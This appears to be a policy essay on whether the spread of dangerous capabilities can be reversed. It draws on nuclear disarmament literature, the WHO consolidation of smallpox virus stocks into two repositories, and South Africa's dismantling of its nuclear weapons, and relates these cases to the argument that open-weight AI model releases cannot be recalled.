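# Can Proliferation Be Reversed? Consolidation, Disarmament and Renunciation from Smallpox to AI

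## What it means to reverse proliferation, and the argument that it cannot be done

Proliferation is the spread of a dangerous capability to more holders. The term is used mostly for nuclear weapons, which one state had in 1945 and ten have acquired so far, but pathogens and AI models spread too. Reversal is a lasting fall in the number of holders or in what they hold. Almost all the laboratories that held smallpox virus have given it up, and South Africa dismantled the nuclear weapons it had built. Many politicians and researchers still think that proliferation cannot be reversed. Whether these cases refute them depends on exactly what they think is impossible.

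The nuclear version of this argument is decades old. In January 1986 Bruce Kent, vice-chairman of the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, asked in a London local newspaper what Britain's nuclear weapons were for. The prime minister replied in the same paper that April. In *Open letter on nuclear disarmament*, Thatcher (1986) wrote that an ideal world would have no weapons of mass destruction, but "they exist, and they cannot be disinvented". She used the point to argue against Britain disarming alone, but accepted balanced, verifiable reductions. Ford (2024), a former US assistant secretary of state for nonproliferation, goes further in *Critiquing the “Irreversibility” of Nuclear Disarmament* and calls irreversible disarmament a fiction. States built these weapons from scratch once and could do it again, more easily the second time, because everyone now knows that it is possible.

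For AI, the claim concerns open-weight models, whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone may download. "Once released, model weights cannot be recalled" is a key finding of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment guided by more than 100 experts. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) says open-weight models have "no undo button". *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O’Brien and colleagues, 2026) and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* both describe the spread of open weights as irreversible.

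The claim that proliferation cannot be reversed matters because it affects when governments should concentrate control. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which the Chinese open-weight developer Z.AI helped to write, points out that the owner of a closed model can open it later, but nobody can close an open one. Suppose a government sees a chance p that a capability will turn out to be dangerous. Concentrating control today would sacrifice benefits worth B, such as research and competition. If the government waits and the danger proves real, pulling the capability back will impose a burden of R. Leaving aside any harm in the meantime, waiting is better as long as p × R is smaller than B. If reversal is impossible, the government must replace R with the whole harm from the capability, and early control can be worthwhile even when p is small.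 In practice the asymmetry is less clear-cut, since people who hold concentrated control can share it later but may not want to.

### The four premises

As an argument, the claim rests on four premises:

1. Nobody can find all the copies.
2. The holders will not give them up.
3. Former holders can rebuild what they gave up, because the knowledge remains.
4. A reversal will not last.

Whether anyone can find all the copies depends on how many exist, how big they are, and how easily a holder can duplicate and hide them. Whether former holders can rebuild depends mostly on knowledge, both on paper and in people's heads. The other two premises concern motives. Holders refuse to give up a capability because they value it, and a reversal fails to last when a former holder, or its next government, wants the capability again.

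Thatcher and Ford argue that proliferation cannot be reversed because the knowledge remains, while the argument about open-weight AI is that copies of the weights remain. Evidence against one argument may therefore not weaken the other. For example, a team of bomb designers loses its skills some years after it disperses, but a weights file on a disk works as well after ten years as it did on the first day.

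Any one of these four obstacles can prevent reversal in a particular case. But reversal is impossible in general only if at least one of them holds in every case, so a single case in which all four were overcome refutes the general claim. It does not show how many other capabilities could also be reversed. The obstacles also affect each other. A holder who wants to be rid of a stock can lead inspectors to copies that no search would find, so copies are hardest to find when holders are unwilling, or so numerous that nobody knows who they are.

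One reply to the nuclear version accepts the point about knowledge but denies that it matters. A speaker at the Carnegie Council, an institute for ethics in international affairs, called the argument specious because no technology is ever disinvented. Technologies go out of use when something better comes along or when people see that they were a poor idea. The penny-farthing vanished once there were bicycles with two equal wheels, and nobody had to campaign against it. On this view the real question is whether nuclear weapons are useful, which moves the dispute from knowledge to motives. But penny-farthing riders had a better bicycle to switch to, whereas Ford argues that states arm because they perceive a need, and that some face threats to their survival that they cannot counter in any other way.

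### The parts of a capability

A capability has six parts: finished objects, materials, production equipment, written knowledge, practical skill, and the will to build and use the thing. For nuclear weapons, Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo (2011), in *Irreversibility in Nuclear Disarmament*, a study commissioned by the Swiss foreign ministry, list the physical parts that decide how easily a state could rearm after dismantling every warhead. They are:

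- intact "pits" (the fissile cores of warheads);
- weapons-usable material in other forms;
- the plants that make such material and shape it into pits;
- the halls where workers assemble warheads;
- the missiles or aircraft that carry them.

Knowledge, in their account, is the link between all this and a working device.

Each of the three kinds of reversal removes something different. Consolidation means moving scattered stocks into a few approved places and destroying the rest. Disarmament means a holder destroys or hands over finished weapons. Renunciation means a holder or would-be holder gives up a programme, finished or not.

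| Part | Consolidation | Disarmament | Renunciation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished objects | Gone from most holders | Gone | Gone, if there were any |
| Materials | Gone from most holders | May stay | Usually gone |
| Production equipment | Stays | May stay | Gone or converted |
| Written knowledge | Stays | Stays | Often stays |
| Practical skill | Stays | Stays at first | Stays at first |
| Will | May stay | May stay | Gone, at least officially |

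A hard case for these definitions is a state that scraps its warheads but keeps their highly enriched uranium (HEU). HEU contains at least 20% of the isotope U-235, and weapons usually use a much higher share. The state has disarmed, since it has no finished weapon. It has not consolidated, because the same state still holds the uranium. It is doubtful that it has renounced its programme, because it has kept the ingredient that is hardest to make. This still counts as a reversal, since the state holds less than it did, but a shallow one. A glossary from the Washington Institute, a US think tank, describes a state with weapons-grade material and the necessary know-how, skills and infrastructure as perhaps weeks from a bomb.

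How shallow depends on the form of the uranium. If the state keeps intact pits, it can put them back into warheads. If it has melted them down, it must cast and machine new ones. If it has diluted the uranium to the level of reactor fuel, it must enrich the uranium again. Seals and inspections would make rearming easier to detect, but Cliff and colleagues stress that monitoring can only deter a state from rearming, not physically stop it. They conclude that all disarmament is reversible, though some is much easier to reverse, and suggest calling such states "unarmed" rather than "disarmed".

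A state may also have a legitimate reason to keep the uranium. After the Cold War the United States dismantled thousands of warheads but kept others in storage in case relations worsened. Without that reserve, Ford argues, the reductions would have been slower and might have stopped sooner. Some plans for a world without nuclear weapons use similar reasoning. In *The Abolition* (1984) the writer Jonathan Schell proposed that every former nuclear power keep the means to rebuild, so that each would deter the others from cheating. Ford doubts that this would work, and so did the strategist Thomas Schelling. Still, the easier it is to rebuild a weapon, the less a holder risks by giving it up. Keeping the means to rebuild can therefore weaken the premise that holders won't disarm while strengthening the premise that weapons can be rebuilt.

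### Ritchie: unmaking a weapons complex

In *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, the political scientist Ritchie (2023) treats a nuclear weapons complex as a system that people have to maintain, rather than a list of parts that could be removed one at a time. The idea comes from science and technology studies, which looks at how technologies and societies shape each other. Governments must fund the complex, laboratories must train recruits, engineers must refurbish warheads, and politicians must go on believing that it is worth the money. If enough of this stops, the system breaks down, and rebuilding it gets harder with time.

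Ritchie divides what holds the system together into four elements: materials, competencies, institutions and meanings, which are the shared beliefs about what the weapons are for. The framework's main distinction is between breaking the links among these elements and losing the elements themselves. In what the literature calls weak decline, nobody makes or uses the technology, but the plants, experts and organisations lie dormant and can be reconnected. In strong decline, the materials are destroyed, the people who had the competence are gone, or the law forbids parts of the technology. A state can still rebuild the technology after strong decline, but with great difficulty. Tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and pass on in person, matters a good deal because documents alone do not restore it.

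On this account, irreversibility depends on both capacity and intent. A disarming state lowers its capacity when it closes plants and lets expertise lapse. Its intent changes when it comes to see the weapons differently, in the extreme case as shameful. Ritchie compares this with slavery and chemical warfare, which a country like Britain could in principle make legitimate again, though it is hard to imagine how. Ending a system also takes new institutions. The ban on nuclear tests, for example, needed a treaty organisation and a worldwide network of monitoring stations.

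Ritchie extends a scale proposed by Cliff and colleagues, which measures the cost and difficulty of rearming. At the low end, a state has dismantled its warheads but kept everything else, including the components. Further up, it has abandoned all means of producing them. The next steps are limits on civil nuclear power, then general disarmament, and finally a decline of militarism in the wider culture. Ritchie acknowledges that no step can guarantee a state will never rearm, because a government determined to do so, whatever the time and cost, probably could.

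The main evidence comes from the United States in the 1990s. After the Soviet Union collapsed, senior officials lost interest in nuclear weapons, nuclear work became a poor career choice for military officers, and the laboratories struggled to recruit. The closure of the Rocky Flats plant in Colorado ended production of the W88 warhead, and one estimate was that moving the plant's work elsewhere would take 12 years or more. This decay happened without any decision to disarm. Congress and the government noticed it and spent heavily to stop it, mainly through a programme to maintain warheads without test explosions.

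The episode supports the claim that a weapons complex decays unless people work to sustain it. It is weaker evidence that a complex would decay completely, because the US government intervened. Ritchie grants that the analysis is speculative, since no established nuclear power has yet disarmed. Ford regrets the same shrinkage because the United States can no longer quickly make large numbers of new weapons, which may have encouraged Russia and China to build up theirs. Ritchie and Ford both accept that capacity erodes and that a determined state could restore it, but they disagree about whether the erosion is desirable.

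### Three measures for every case

If reversal is a matter of degree, each case should be measured mainly by how many holders there are, how long rebuilding would take, and how confident observers can be that nothing is hidden.

The simplest measure is the number of holders, provided one specifies what they hold. When a state scraps its warheads but keeps the uranium, the number of states with nuclear weapons falls by one, while the number with weapons-usable uranium stays the same.

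Rebuilding time is how long a former holder would need to regain the capability, and it depends on what the holder wants back. US nuclear testing, which Ritchie traces in detail, illustrates this. A 1993 presidential directive required the Department of Energy to be able to test again within 24 to 36 months. In 2017 the department's planning figures were 6 to 10 months for a simple test, 24 to 36 months for a fully instrumented one, and 60 months for a test of a new capability. Official figures can be too optimistic. In 2021 analysts at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory concluded that the country would struggle to meet its own deadlines, because the test teams had dispersed after the last explosion in 1992 and most of the equipment had fallen into disuse. They cited a retired Los Alamos official, John Hopkins, who thought the whole process would have to be "reinvented, not simply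 resumed". If a country that meant to stay ready, and paid for it, lost so much of its readiness, estimates for countries that have given up the capability should have wide margins of error.

To be confident that a state is hiding nothing, nuclear inspectors check that its declaration is both correct, meaning that everything in it is true, and complete, meaning that it leaves nothing out. If a state declares 400 kg of HEU, inspectors can largely establish correctness by weighing and sampling the metal. Completeness is harder to establish because they must show that there is no more uranium anywhere else. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) learned this in Iraq, where it had inspected declared material for years before uncovering an undeclared weapons programme after the 1991 Gulf War.

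One way to test completeness is to calculate how much a plant should have produced. An enrichment plant splits natural uranium, with 0.711% U-235, into an enriched product and a depleted waste. All the U-235 that goes in must come out in one or the other, which gives

P = F × (f − w) / (p − w)

where F is the mass of uranium fed in, P the mass of product, and f, p and w the shares of U-235 in the feed, the product and the waste. Take 100 tonnes of feed and a product of 90% U-235. If the waste contains 0.30%, the plant made about 458 kg of HEU. If it contains 0.35%, the plant made about 403 kg. So a doubt of 0.05 percentage points about some old drums of waste leaves a gap of 55 kg. That much HEU contains about 50 kg of U-235, twice the amount the IAEA treats as enough for one weapon. Inspectors can narrow such a gap with operating records and interviews, but they rarely close it.

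For a computer file there is no such sum to do, because copying it uses nothing up.

### How often states have turned back

In the 1960s many people expected dozens of nuclear powers. *Never Say Never Again* (Levite, 2002) tried to explain why they never appeared. Many states had started towards the bomb and turned back, or had held back from the start. Others had hedged, keeping the option open without building a weapon. Levite gave most of the credit to the United States, for creating a political climate that encouraged restraint, and warned that some of these states might start again.

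*When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* (Bleek 2017) provides the most useful newer count. Since the late 1930s, 31 countries are known to have at least explored a nuclear weapons programme, and ten acquired deliverable weapons. Published summaries disagree about how many launched a programme. The Belfer Center at Harvard gives 17 in its summary of Bleek, while the Center for Nonproliferation Studies gives 16. Of the ten countries that acquired weapons, nine still have them, and only South Africa has given them up. The rate of reversal therefore depends on who counts as a holder. It is 22 of 31 among countries that at least explored a programme, 8 of 17 or 7 of 16 among those that launched one, and one of ten among those that acquired weapons.

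| Countries that... | Total | Now without weapons | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquired their own weapons | 10 | 1 | 10% |
| Acquired or inherited weapons | 13 | 4 | 31% |
| Launched a programme | 16 or 17 | 7 or 8 | 44–47% |
| At least explored one | 31 | 22 | 71% |

The second row adds Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan, which had Soviet weapons on their soil in 1991. Ford would probably leave them out, arguing that they could neither maintain the weapons nor use them effectively. The last two rows are upper limits, because a country without weapons may still be working towards them. They also combine very different decisions. A government that dropped a feasibility study had little to lose, so its choice is poor evidence of what a government with a finished arsenal would do. Reversal is the usual outcome if abandoned research counts, but it has happened only once if the count is limited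 to self-built arsenals.

The count also depends on how reversal is defined. In the Washington Institute glossary, "nuclear reversal" means that a state halts its effort and settles for hedging, perhaps only for a time, and "rollback" means that it abandons its ambitions or disarms. A state that hedges for five years and then restarts its effort would count as a reversal in that sense, even without a lasting fall in what anyone holds.

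Many reversals also seem to have been shallow. Mattiacci and Jones treated proliferation as a process that can run in both directions and estimated what moves states between its stages. They found that nuclear latency, the technical ability to build weapons before a state has built any, made states more likely to pursue and acquire the bomb. It also made them more likely to give up a programme, because restarting later would be cheaper. The states that turn back may therefore often be those that could rebuild quickly, which cannot be seen from the number of nuclear-armed states alone.

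The lasting cases also all came during or after a large political change. Argentina and Brazil ended early-stage programmes and set up a joint agency to inspect each other's nuclear material after military rule had ended in both countries in the 1980s. South Africa disarmed during the transition from apartheid, and the three Soviet successor states did so after the Soviet Union collapsed. Ford infers that large political changes have to come first, and that treaty clauses and inspection protocols do comparatively little. The inference is plausible but hard to test, because there are so few cases and they all fall within roughly ten years.

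## Consolidation: smallpox virus from 75 laboratories to two

Smallpox killed about a third of the people who caught it. A vaccination campaign led by the World Health Organization (WHO) wiped it out, and the last natural case occurred in Somalia in October 1977. The campaign did not aim to destroy variola virus, which causes smallpox, and many laboratories kept it in their freezers. In 1976 nobody knew how many. By the end of 1983, as far as WHO could tell, only two laboratories still had it. Smallpox is therefore a good test of the premise that nobody can find all the copies of something once it has spread.

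*Potential Sources for a Return of Smallpox* (Fenner and colleagues, 1988), a chapter in the standard history of the eradication campaign, gives the most detailed account of the consolidation. Fenner and his colleagues took part in the effort, and Fenner, an Australian virologist, had chaired the commission that certified eradication. They knew the details well but were also judging their own work.

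### Finding the holders

In 1975 WHO's Smallpox Eradication unit asked 181 governments whether any laboratory in their country held the virus. It also asked the directors of 823 laboratories on WHO's world list of virus laboratories. Some past users might not be on that list, so the staff searched *Index Medicus*, an index of medical papers, for work on variola virus from the previous few decades and wrote to the laboratories that had published it.

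In May 1976 the World Health Assembly, where WHO's member states decide its policy, asked governments and laboratories to help prepare an international registry of smallpox virus stocks, similar to the registers some researchers now propose for AI chips. It also urged every laboratory that did not need the virus to destroy it. WHO then told laboratories they could either destroy their stocks or send them to one of two WHO collaborating centres, at the Centers for Disease Control (CDC) in Atlanta and the Research Institute for Viral Preparations in Moscow. It asked governments to report what their laboratories had done. India had already surveyed its laboratories, and reported that they had destroyed all their stocks by the end of 1976.

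All but five governments replied. China was the only large country that did not, and an institute in Beijing turned out to hold the virus. Including that institute, the count for 1975 was 75 laboratories.

| End of year | Laboratories with the virus | Some of the changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 75 | First count |
| 1977 | 18 | 57 laboratories had given up their stocks by July |
| 1978 | 13 | Birmingham destroyed its stock |
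| 1979 | 7 | Five of the last eight European holders gave up theirs |
| 1980 | 6 | A US Army laboratory sent its stock to Atlanta |
| 1981 | 4 | The Netherlands sent its stock to Atlanta |
| 1982 | 3 | Porton Down, in England, sent its stock to Atlanta |
| 1983 | 2 | South Africa destroyed its stock |

Most of the fall in the number of laboratories holding the virus came in the first two years, in response to little more than a letter and a resolution. The last few laboratories took much longer to persuade than the first 57. By July 1977, all 13 holders in WHO's South-East Asia region, which includes India, had given up the virus, but 10 of the 29 in Europe still had it.

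### Why laboratories gave the virus up

Most of these laboratories had kept the virus for diagnosis. When a doctor sent in a sample from a suspected case, a virologist compared it with a known strain from the freezer. The directors did not consider keeping the virus especially dangerous. Their staff were vaccinated, and they worried more about some other microbes in the same freezers. In 1954 two virologists put a patient's scabs in an envelope in a laboratory cupboard and tested one scab every year to see whether the virus was still alive. As smallpox disappeared, laboratories had less reason to keep a strain for comparison.

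The virus also became expensive to keep as safety requirements tightened. In 1969 WHO recommended little more than good technique, yearly vaccination and a separate room with a vestibule. In 1977 a WHO expert group called for sealed gloveboxes, sterilisation of air and waste, and strict control of who could enter. Even the centres in Atlanta and Moscow needed more than three years to build and test laboratories to the new standard, and neither did any research on live variola virus in that time. In December 1979 Fenner's commission recommended that no more than four centres hold the virus, all of them open to WHO inspection.

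By then a laboratory had caused an outbreak. Janet Parker, a medical photographer, worked one floor above the smallpox laboratory at the University of Birmingham's medical school in England. She fell ill with smallpox in August 1978, ten months after the last natural case, and died in September. Her mother also caught it but survived. Investigators linked the virus to the laboratory, but how it had reached Parker remained in dispute. Henry Bedson, the professor in charge of the laboratory, died by suicide that September. According to Fenner and colleagues, his death and the press coverage had a dramatic effect on laboratory directors elsewhere in Europe. The outbreak therefore helps to explain why some of the most reluctant laboratories gave up their virus, but not the much larger fall in the number of holders before it.

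South Africa held out longest. Its National Institute for Virology had not used its strains for years, but apartheid had isolated the country politically, and its health officials feared that without the virus they could not diagnose an unexpected case. *Post-Eradication Operations*, another chapter of the same history, describes how the British virologist Keith Dumbell removed this objection. He had copied fragments of the virus's DNA into bacteria, and he gave the South Africans a set. The fragments could not cause an infection but could still be used for diagnosis. On 9 December 1983 the country's health minister destroyed 177 vials in a steam steriliser while Dumbell watched. No strain was lost, because the same isolates remained available in Atlanta.

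Other laboratories also gave up less than it might seem. The commission recommended that scientists with an approved experiment be able to do it at one of the collaborating centres, so a laboratory could give up its stock without ending its research. The holders agreed because the virus was losing its value to them and they could still get access to it if they needed to. Their agreement is poor evidence that holders would give up something they still wanted for themselves.

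### What the registry missed

Scientists in Atlanta could examine the stocks that laboratories sent them. It was much harder to know whether the laboratories that declared nothing had searched properly, because WHO relied mainly on letters. About 750 laboratories reported that they had no virus. If each had a one in a thousand chance of being wrong, the chance that all of them were right is about 47%; if each had a one in a hundred chance of being wrong, that figure is less than 0.1%. Inspectors also could not compare what a laboratory had made with what it declared, as they can with enriched uranium, because anyone with one live vial can grow more.

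Fenner and colleagues report that virologists in several laboratories found the virus after declaring in good faith that they had none. They destroyed it privately or took it to the nearest collaborating centre, so the true number of holders in 1975 was somewhat higher than 75. In 1979 forgotten stocks turned up in laboratories in California and Tanzania, the latter during a visit by a WHO commission. Another report, from London in 1985, was unconfirmed. Stocks can be forgotten because laboratories seldom clear out a deep freezer completely, and the people who remember what is in it eventually leave.

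The best-known find came on 1 July 2014, when a scientist at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found boxes containing old vials of smallpox virus while taking inventory of a cold storage area on the National Institutes of Health campus in Maryland, according to Pink Sheet's *Smallpox Discovery Prompts FDA Action Plan; Move To White Oak Unchanged*. Asher (2026) notes in *6 forgotten smallpox samples have been found in a US lab* that the six vials were freeze-dried and dated from the 1950s. They were correctly labelled, according to *Smallpox vials from 1950s found in FDA lab*, a news report from that month, but had sat unnoticed for decades. CDC moved them to Atlanta and confirmed overnight that they contained smallpox. Further tests showed that the virus in at least two of them could still grow. The United States was one of the two approved holders and had good reason to search its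 own laboratories, yet it missed live virus in a government building for more than 30 years.

Variola virus had also got into cultures that were supposed to contain something else, so a search for labels would not have been enough. In the 1960s a Dutch laboratory isolated unfamiliar poxviruses from monkey kidney cells. Between 1971 and 1975 scientists in Moscow reported similar "whitepox" viruses in 4 of 61 wild animals from Zaire. This alarmed WHO, because a virus that lived in wild animals could return even if every laboratory destroyed its stocks. But CDC tested 930 animals from the area and found no whitepox virus. DNA comparisons then showed that the whitepox viruses were variola virus, and Fenner and colleagues concluded that they were most likely laboratory contaminants.

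Some people outside laboratories also held the virus. Before vaccination, people protected themselves by variolation, the deliberate infection of someone with material from a smallpox patient. In parts of northern China, practitioners kept this material in sealed jars with honey, topped it up with fresh material and kept it potent by infecting family members each year. They caused outbreaks in the 1960s, years after the last reported cases in the area, and WHO did not learn of this until 1984. However, nobody had to find every jar. Tests on material from practitioners in Afghanistan showed that the virus rarely survived in it for as long as a year, and without new patients there was no source of fresh material.

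The virus's biology greatly helped WHO. Copies died unless somebody renewed them or preserved them by freezing or freeze-drying, and a laboratory that had given up its stock could not get a new one from nature. Consolidating anthrax this way would have been impossible, because the bacterium survives in soil in many parts of the world. The remaining problem was preserved copies that people had forgotten or were hiding.

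### The Soviet weapons programme

The Soviet Union was a main sponsor of the eradication campaign and one of the largest donors to WHO's emergency vaccine reserve. It also hosted one of the two official repositories. At the same time, its military was preparing smallpox virus as a weapon.

Ken Alibek, the former second in command of Biopreparat, the Soviet organisation that developed biological weapons behind a civilian front, moved to the United States in 1992. Alibek's memoir *Biohazard* (1999) describes a military stockpile of about 20 tonnes of smallpox agent, and work on new production methods at the VECTOR institute in Siberia during the 1980s. The evidence for the tonnage is largely Alibek's own account, but Russian President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992 that the country had continued to develop biological weapons after joining the 1972 treaty that banned them. Russia moved its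 official smallpox repository from Moscow to VECTOR in 1994. *Trump’s W.H.O. Exit Throws Smallpox Defenses Into Upheaval* (2025), a New York Times article, reports a US intelligence assessment that Russia probably still hides some of the virus for military use.

WHO's inspections could hardly have exposed this. Its teams visited laboratories that had declared the virus and worked through a safety checklist, but they had no authority to search military sites. The Moscow repository could therefore pass every inspection while another part of the same government made the virus by the tonne.

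Eradication also made a secret stock of the virus more valuable as a weapon. In 1970 consultants to WHO thought a large-scale smallpox attack unlikely against countries that vaccinated their people regularly. By 1985 no country was still routinely vaccinating the public, and the number of people without immunity grew each year. Fenner and colleagues recognised that somebody might have kept a stock for warfare, but thought that health services could contain an outbreak, since smallpox spreads fairly slowly and vaccine was available. In 1986 a committee that Fenner chaired advised WHO that it no longer needed a global vaccine reserve. They made these judgements before Alibek's account became public.

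The consolidation therefore did more to reduce the risk of accidents than the risk of a deliberate attack. The risk of accidents depends mostly on how many laboratories handle the virus, and WHO reduced the known number from 75 to two. Nobody is known to have caught smallpox since the Birmingham outbreak. Forgotten vials add less to this risk, provided whoever finds them destroys them or hands them over. The reduction is much less reassuring about a deliberate attack, because a single hidden stock would be enough and WHO could not show that there was none. Much of the success also came from holders who cooperated, including some who found stocks they had wrongly declared not to exist, and a state that lied to WHO would not cooperate in this way.

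### Whether to destroy the last two stocks

In March 1986 Fenner's committee advised WHO that laboratories no longer needed live virus, because cloned DNA from five strains would be enough for diagnosis and the historical record. It recommended destroying the remaining stocks in Atlanta and Moscow. In September 1994 a ten-member WHO committee unanimously reached the same view, judging that the possible harm from an accident or biological warfare outweighed the benefits of research, as Kreeger reported in *Smallpox Extermination Proposal Stirs Scientists*. Member states agreed on a plan for destruction in 1996, but they have put it off ever since.

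The case for keeping the virus rests partly on gaps in the registry. Smallpox could return from an unknown stock, and scientists may need the live virus to develop drugs and tests against it. Asher gives the counterargument that scientists already have the full genome and much other data, and that manufacturers can make vaccine without variola virus. A review that WHO commissioned in 2010 found no essential public health purpose for the known stocks. But destroying them would not eliminate any hidden stocks, and scientists can now assemble poxviruses from synthetic DNA.

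The possibility of hidden stocks justifies preparing for an outbreak, but it justifies keeping live virus only if the preparations depend on it. Vaccine work does not seem to depend on it. The case for keeping live virus is stronger for antiviral drugs. WHO told its member states in 2025 that resistance to tecovirimat, one of the two approved smallpox drugs, had appeared in rare cases among patients who took it for a long time against mpox, a related disease. In November 2024, its advisory committee had recommended that both repositories continue to develop new antivirals. It wanted them to use as little live virus as possible for diagnostic tests.

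Governments have argued about the stocks for decades. In 2005 many objected to US plans to genetically alter the virus, according to Global Health Watch's *Smallpox eradication*. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn described a "stormy discussion" at WHO over whether to keep the samples, as Russia and the United States wished. Positions had changed little by January 2024, judging by the WHO executive board's *Provisional Summary Record of the Eleventh Meeting* (2024). The United States wanted to delay destroying the virus until the world was ready for an outbreak and nobody needed the virus to develop countermeasures. Russia wanted more research with live virus. Thailand still favoured destruction, and said the countries that insisted on keeping the virus should pay for cheap vaccines and drugs for developing countries.

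A few months later the World Health Assembly, which had repeatedly postponed the planned destruction of the virus, endorsed keeping it, as its advisory committee had recommended by consensus. The Assembly plans to review whether to destroy the virus in 2029, or sooner if necessary, according to WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)*.

Until then, confidence in the two repositories depends on inspections. WHO is supposed to inspect each one every two years, but its *Biosafety inspection reports* lists no visit to VECTOR between February 2019 and October 2023. VECTOR's most recent inspection was in November 2025. The United States completed its withdrawal from WHO on 22 January 2026, according to CDC's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026). Thomas Frieden, a former CDC director, had warned in 2025 that the country would lose its means of inspecting the Russian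 laboratory if it left.

Inspections in Atlanta continued after the withdrawal. A WHO team inspected the CDC repository from 27 April to 1 May 2026. WHO (2026) reported that the team found no problem needing immediate correction and asked CDC for a plan to deal with the remaining points.

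## Disarmament: South Africa dismantles weapons it had built

Most of the laboratories that gave up smallpox virus had little use for it. Nuclear weapons should be harder to give up, especially for a state that has spent years building its own. South Africa is the only such state to have disarmed, so it is the most direct test of the premise that holders will not give up a dangerous capability.

When F. W. de Klerk became president in September 1989, South Africa had six nuclear devices and was building a seventh. Aircraft could deliver five of them, and the oldest was meant only for an underground demonstration. All were gun-type designs, which fire one piece of highly enriched uranium into another. *A Technical Retrospective of the Former South African Nuclear Weapon Programme* (Kelley, 2020) gives their expected yield as 14 to 19 kilotons, similar to the Hiroshima bomb. Kelley, a US weapons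 engineer, was the only member of the IAEA's inspection team with clearance to examine the designs.

The state's Atomic Energy Corporation (AEC) made the HEU at a pilot enrichment plant near Pretoria, and the state arms company, Armscor, built the deliverable weapons. Stumpf (1995), who headed the AEC, put the cost of the whole programme at less than 680 million rand, or about $200 million. According to Stumpf, the government never meant to use the weapons in battle. If Soviet-backed forces threatened the country, the government would first privately tell powers such as the United States about the weapons. If they did not step in, it would acknowledge the weapons publicly or test one.

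### From the order to the disclosure

The government kept the dismantling as secret as the programme itself. The main dates come from Stumpf, who chaired the committee in charge, and from the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993).

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| November 1989 | De Klerk approves the dismantling in principle |
| 1 February 1990 | The pilot enrichment plant closes |
| 26 February 1990 | De Klerk orders the dismantling in writing |
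| July 1990 | Work starts on the first device |
| March to September 1991 | Armscor returns the melted-down HEU to the AEC |
| 10 July 1991 | South Africa joins the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) |
| 16 September 1991 | Its inspection agreement with the IAEA takes effect |
| 30 October 1991 | It declares its nuclear material to the IAEA |
| 17–23 March 1993 | Officials destroy most of the remaining classified documents |
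| 24 March 1993 | De Klerk tells Parliament about the weapons |

Under the NPT, every member except the five recognised nuclear powers promises not to have nuclear weapons and lets the IAEA inspect its nuclear material. South Africa therefore had to remove the HEU from its weapons before inspectors arrived. Armscor's engineers took out the cores, melted them and cast the metal into ingots. An independent auditor, the retired physicist Wynand Mouton, tracked the uranium's return to the AEC. The last of it arrived during the night of 5 September 1991, eight weeks after South Africa had joined the treaty and eleven days before the inspection agreement took effect.

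Accounts differ on when South Africa destroyed the rest of each weapon. Stumpf reported that the dismantling was essentially complete by the end of June 1991. Kelley writes that Armscor kept the weapons intact, apart from their uranium, until 1993 in case the government wanted to restart the programme. The IAEA's report fits either version, because it gives 1991 only for the uranium and March 1993 as the date by which the sensitive parts had been destroyed or damaged beyond reuse. Stumpf had led the work but had a reason to present it as finished before South Africa joined the NPT. Kelley saw the remains but wrote 27 years later, largely from memory. If Kelley is right, South Africa spent its first 20 months in the treaty with weapons that lacked only their cores, while the uranium for those cores lay about 15 km away. To make the weapons usable again, it would have had to cast and machine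 new cores and, from September 1991, take the uranium while the IAEA was monitoring it.

South Africa had not planned to admit that it had built weapons. According to *I at Least Want to Be Guilty*, a book chapter on other countries' attempts to coerce South Africa, the AEC advised in November 1989 that inspectors would find traces of weapons-grade uranium in the enrichment plant even after a three-year clean-up. The AEC therefore proposed to admit that South Africa had made HEU but not that it had made weapons, and de Klerk agreed. The declaration of October 1991 listed hundreds of kilograms of weapons-grade uranium without explaining what it had been for. The inspectors did not press for an explanation ("They never asked us, so we never had to lie," Stumpf recalled), and the NPT did not require one.

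Officials later said they had kept silent because inspectors were blowing up buildings and equipment in Iraq, and they feared the world would treat South Africa as a second outlaw. That fear may explain why they said nothing in 1991, but the plan predated the inspections by more than a year. In March 1993, with the first democratic election approaching, de Klerk announced that South Africa had built and destroyed a limited nuclear deterrent, and invited the IAEA to examine what was left.

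### Why the government gave the weapons up

Stumpf's main explanation is that the threat had receded. South Africa had been fighting in Angola, where Cuba had as many as 50,000 troops, and in December 1988 Cuba agreed to withdraw them. But Armscor completed another weapon in 1989 and was still building a laboratory for more advanced designs when de Klerk cancelled the programme. The Soviet Union did not collapse until two years after that decision. The smaller threat made it easier to disarm, but the programme continued until de Klerk became president.

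Kelley doubts that the weapons ever mattered much to the country's defence. Armscor found a serious safety defect in about 1982 and, on Kelley's account, delivered no usable weapon until 1988, although the war was going badly in those years. The armed forces seem to have regarded the programme mainly as a drain on their budget. In 1985, long before the ceasefire, the government decided to stop at seven devices. This suggests that de Klerk gave up weapons of modest military value, which makes South Africa a weaker test of whether states will surrender weapons they believe they need to survive.

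Another explanation is that white leaders did not want to leave nuclear weapons to a Black-majority government led by the African National Congress (ANC), the main anti-apartheid movement. *I at Least Want to Be Guilty* treats the end of apartheid as the immediate cause of disarmament. The timing fits well. De Klerk approved the dismantling in November 1989, announced in February 1990 that the government would legalise the ANC and release Nelson Mandela, and had most of the remaining weapons documents destroyed a year before Mandela's election. But most of this evidence is circumstantial. Stumpf remembered that when de Klerk told a few ministers and officials about the plan in September 1989, he said South Africa should regain international respect. He presented democracy and disarmament as the two steps towards it.

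Foreign pressure had mixed results. The United States stopped supplying fuel for a South African research reactor in the mid-1970s. In 1977 Soviet satellites photographed preparations for a nuclear test in the Kalahari desert, and the United States and other governments threatened serious consequences. South Africa cancelled the test but went on to build the weapons. Its leaders believed sanctions would last as long as apartheid, whatever they did about the bomb. Andre Buys, who later chaired Armscor's working group on nuclear strategy, described the reasoning: "If I have to take the punishment, I at least want to be guilty."

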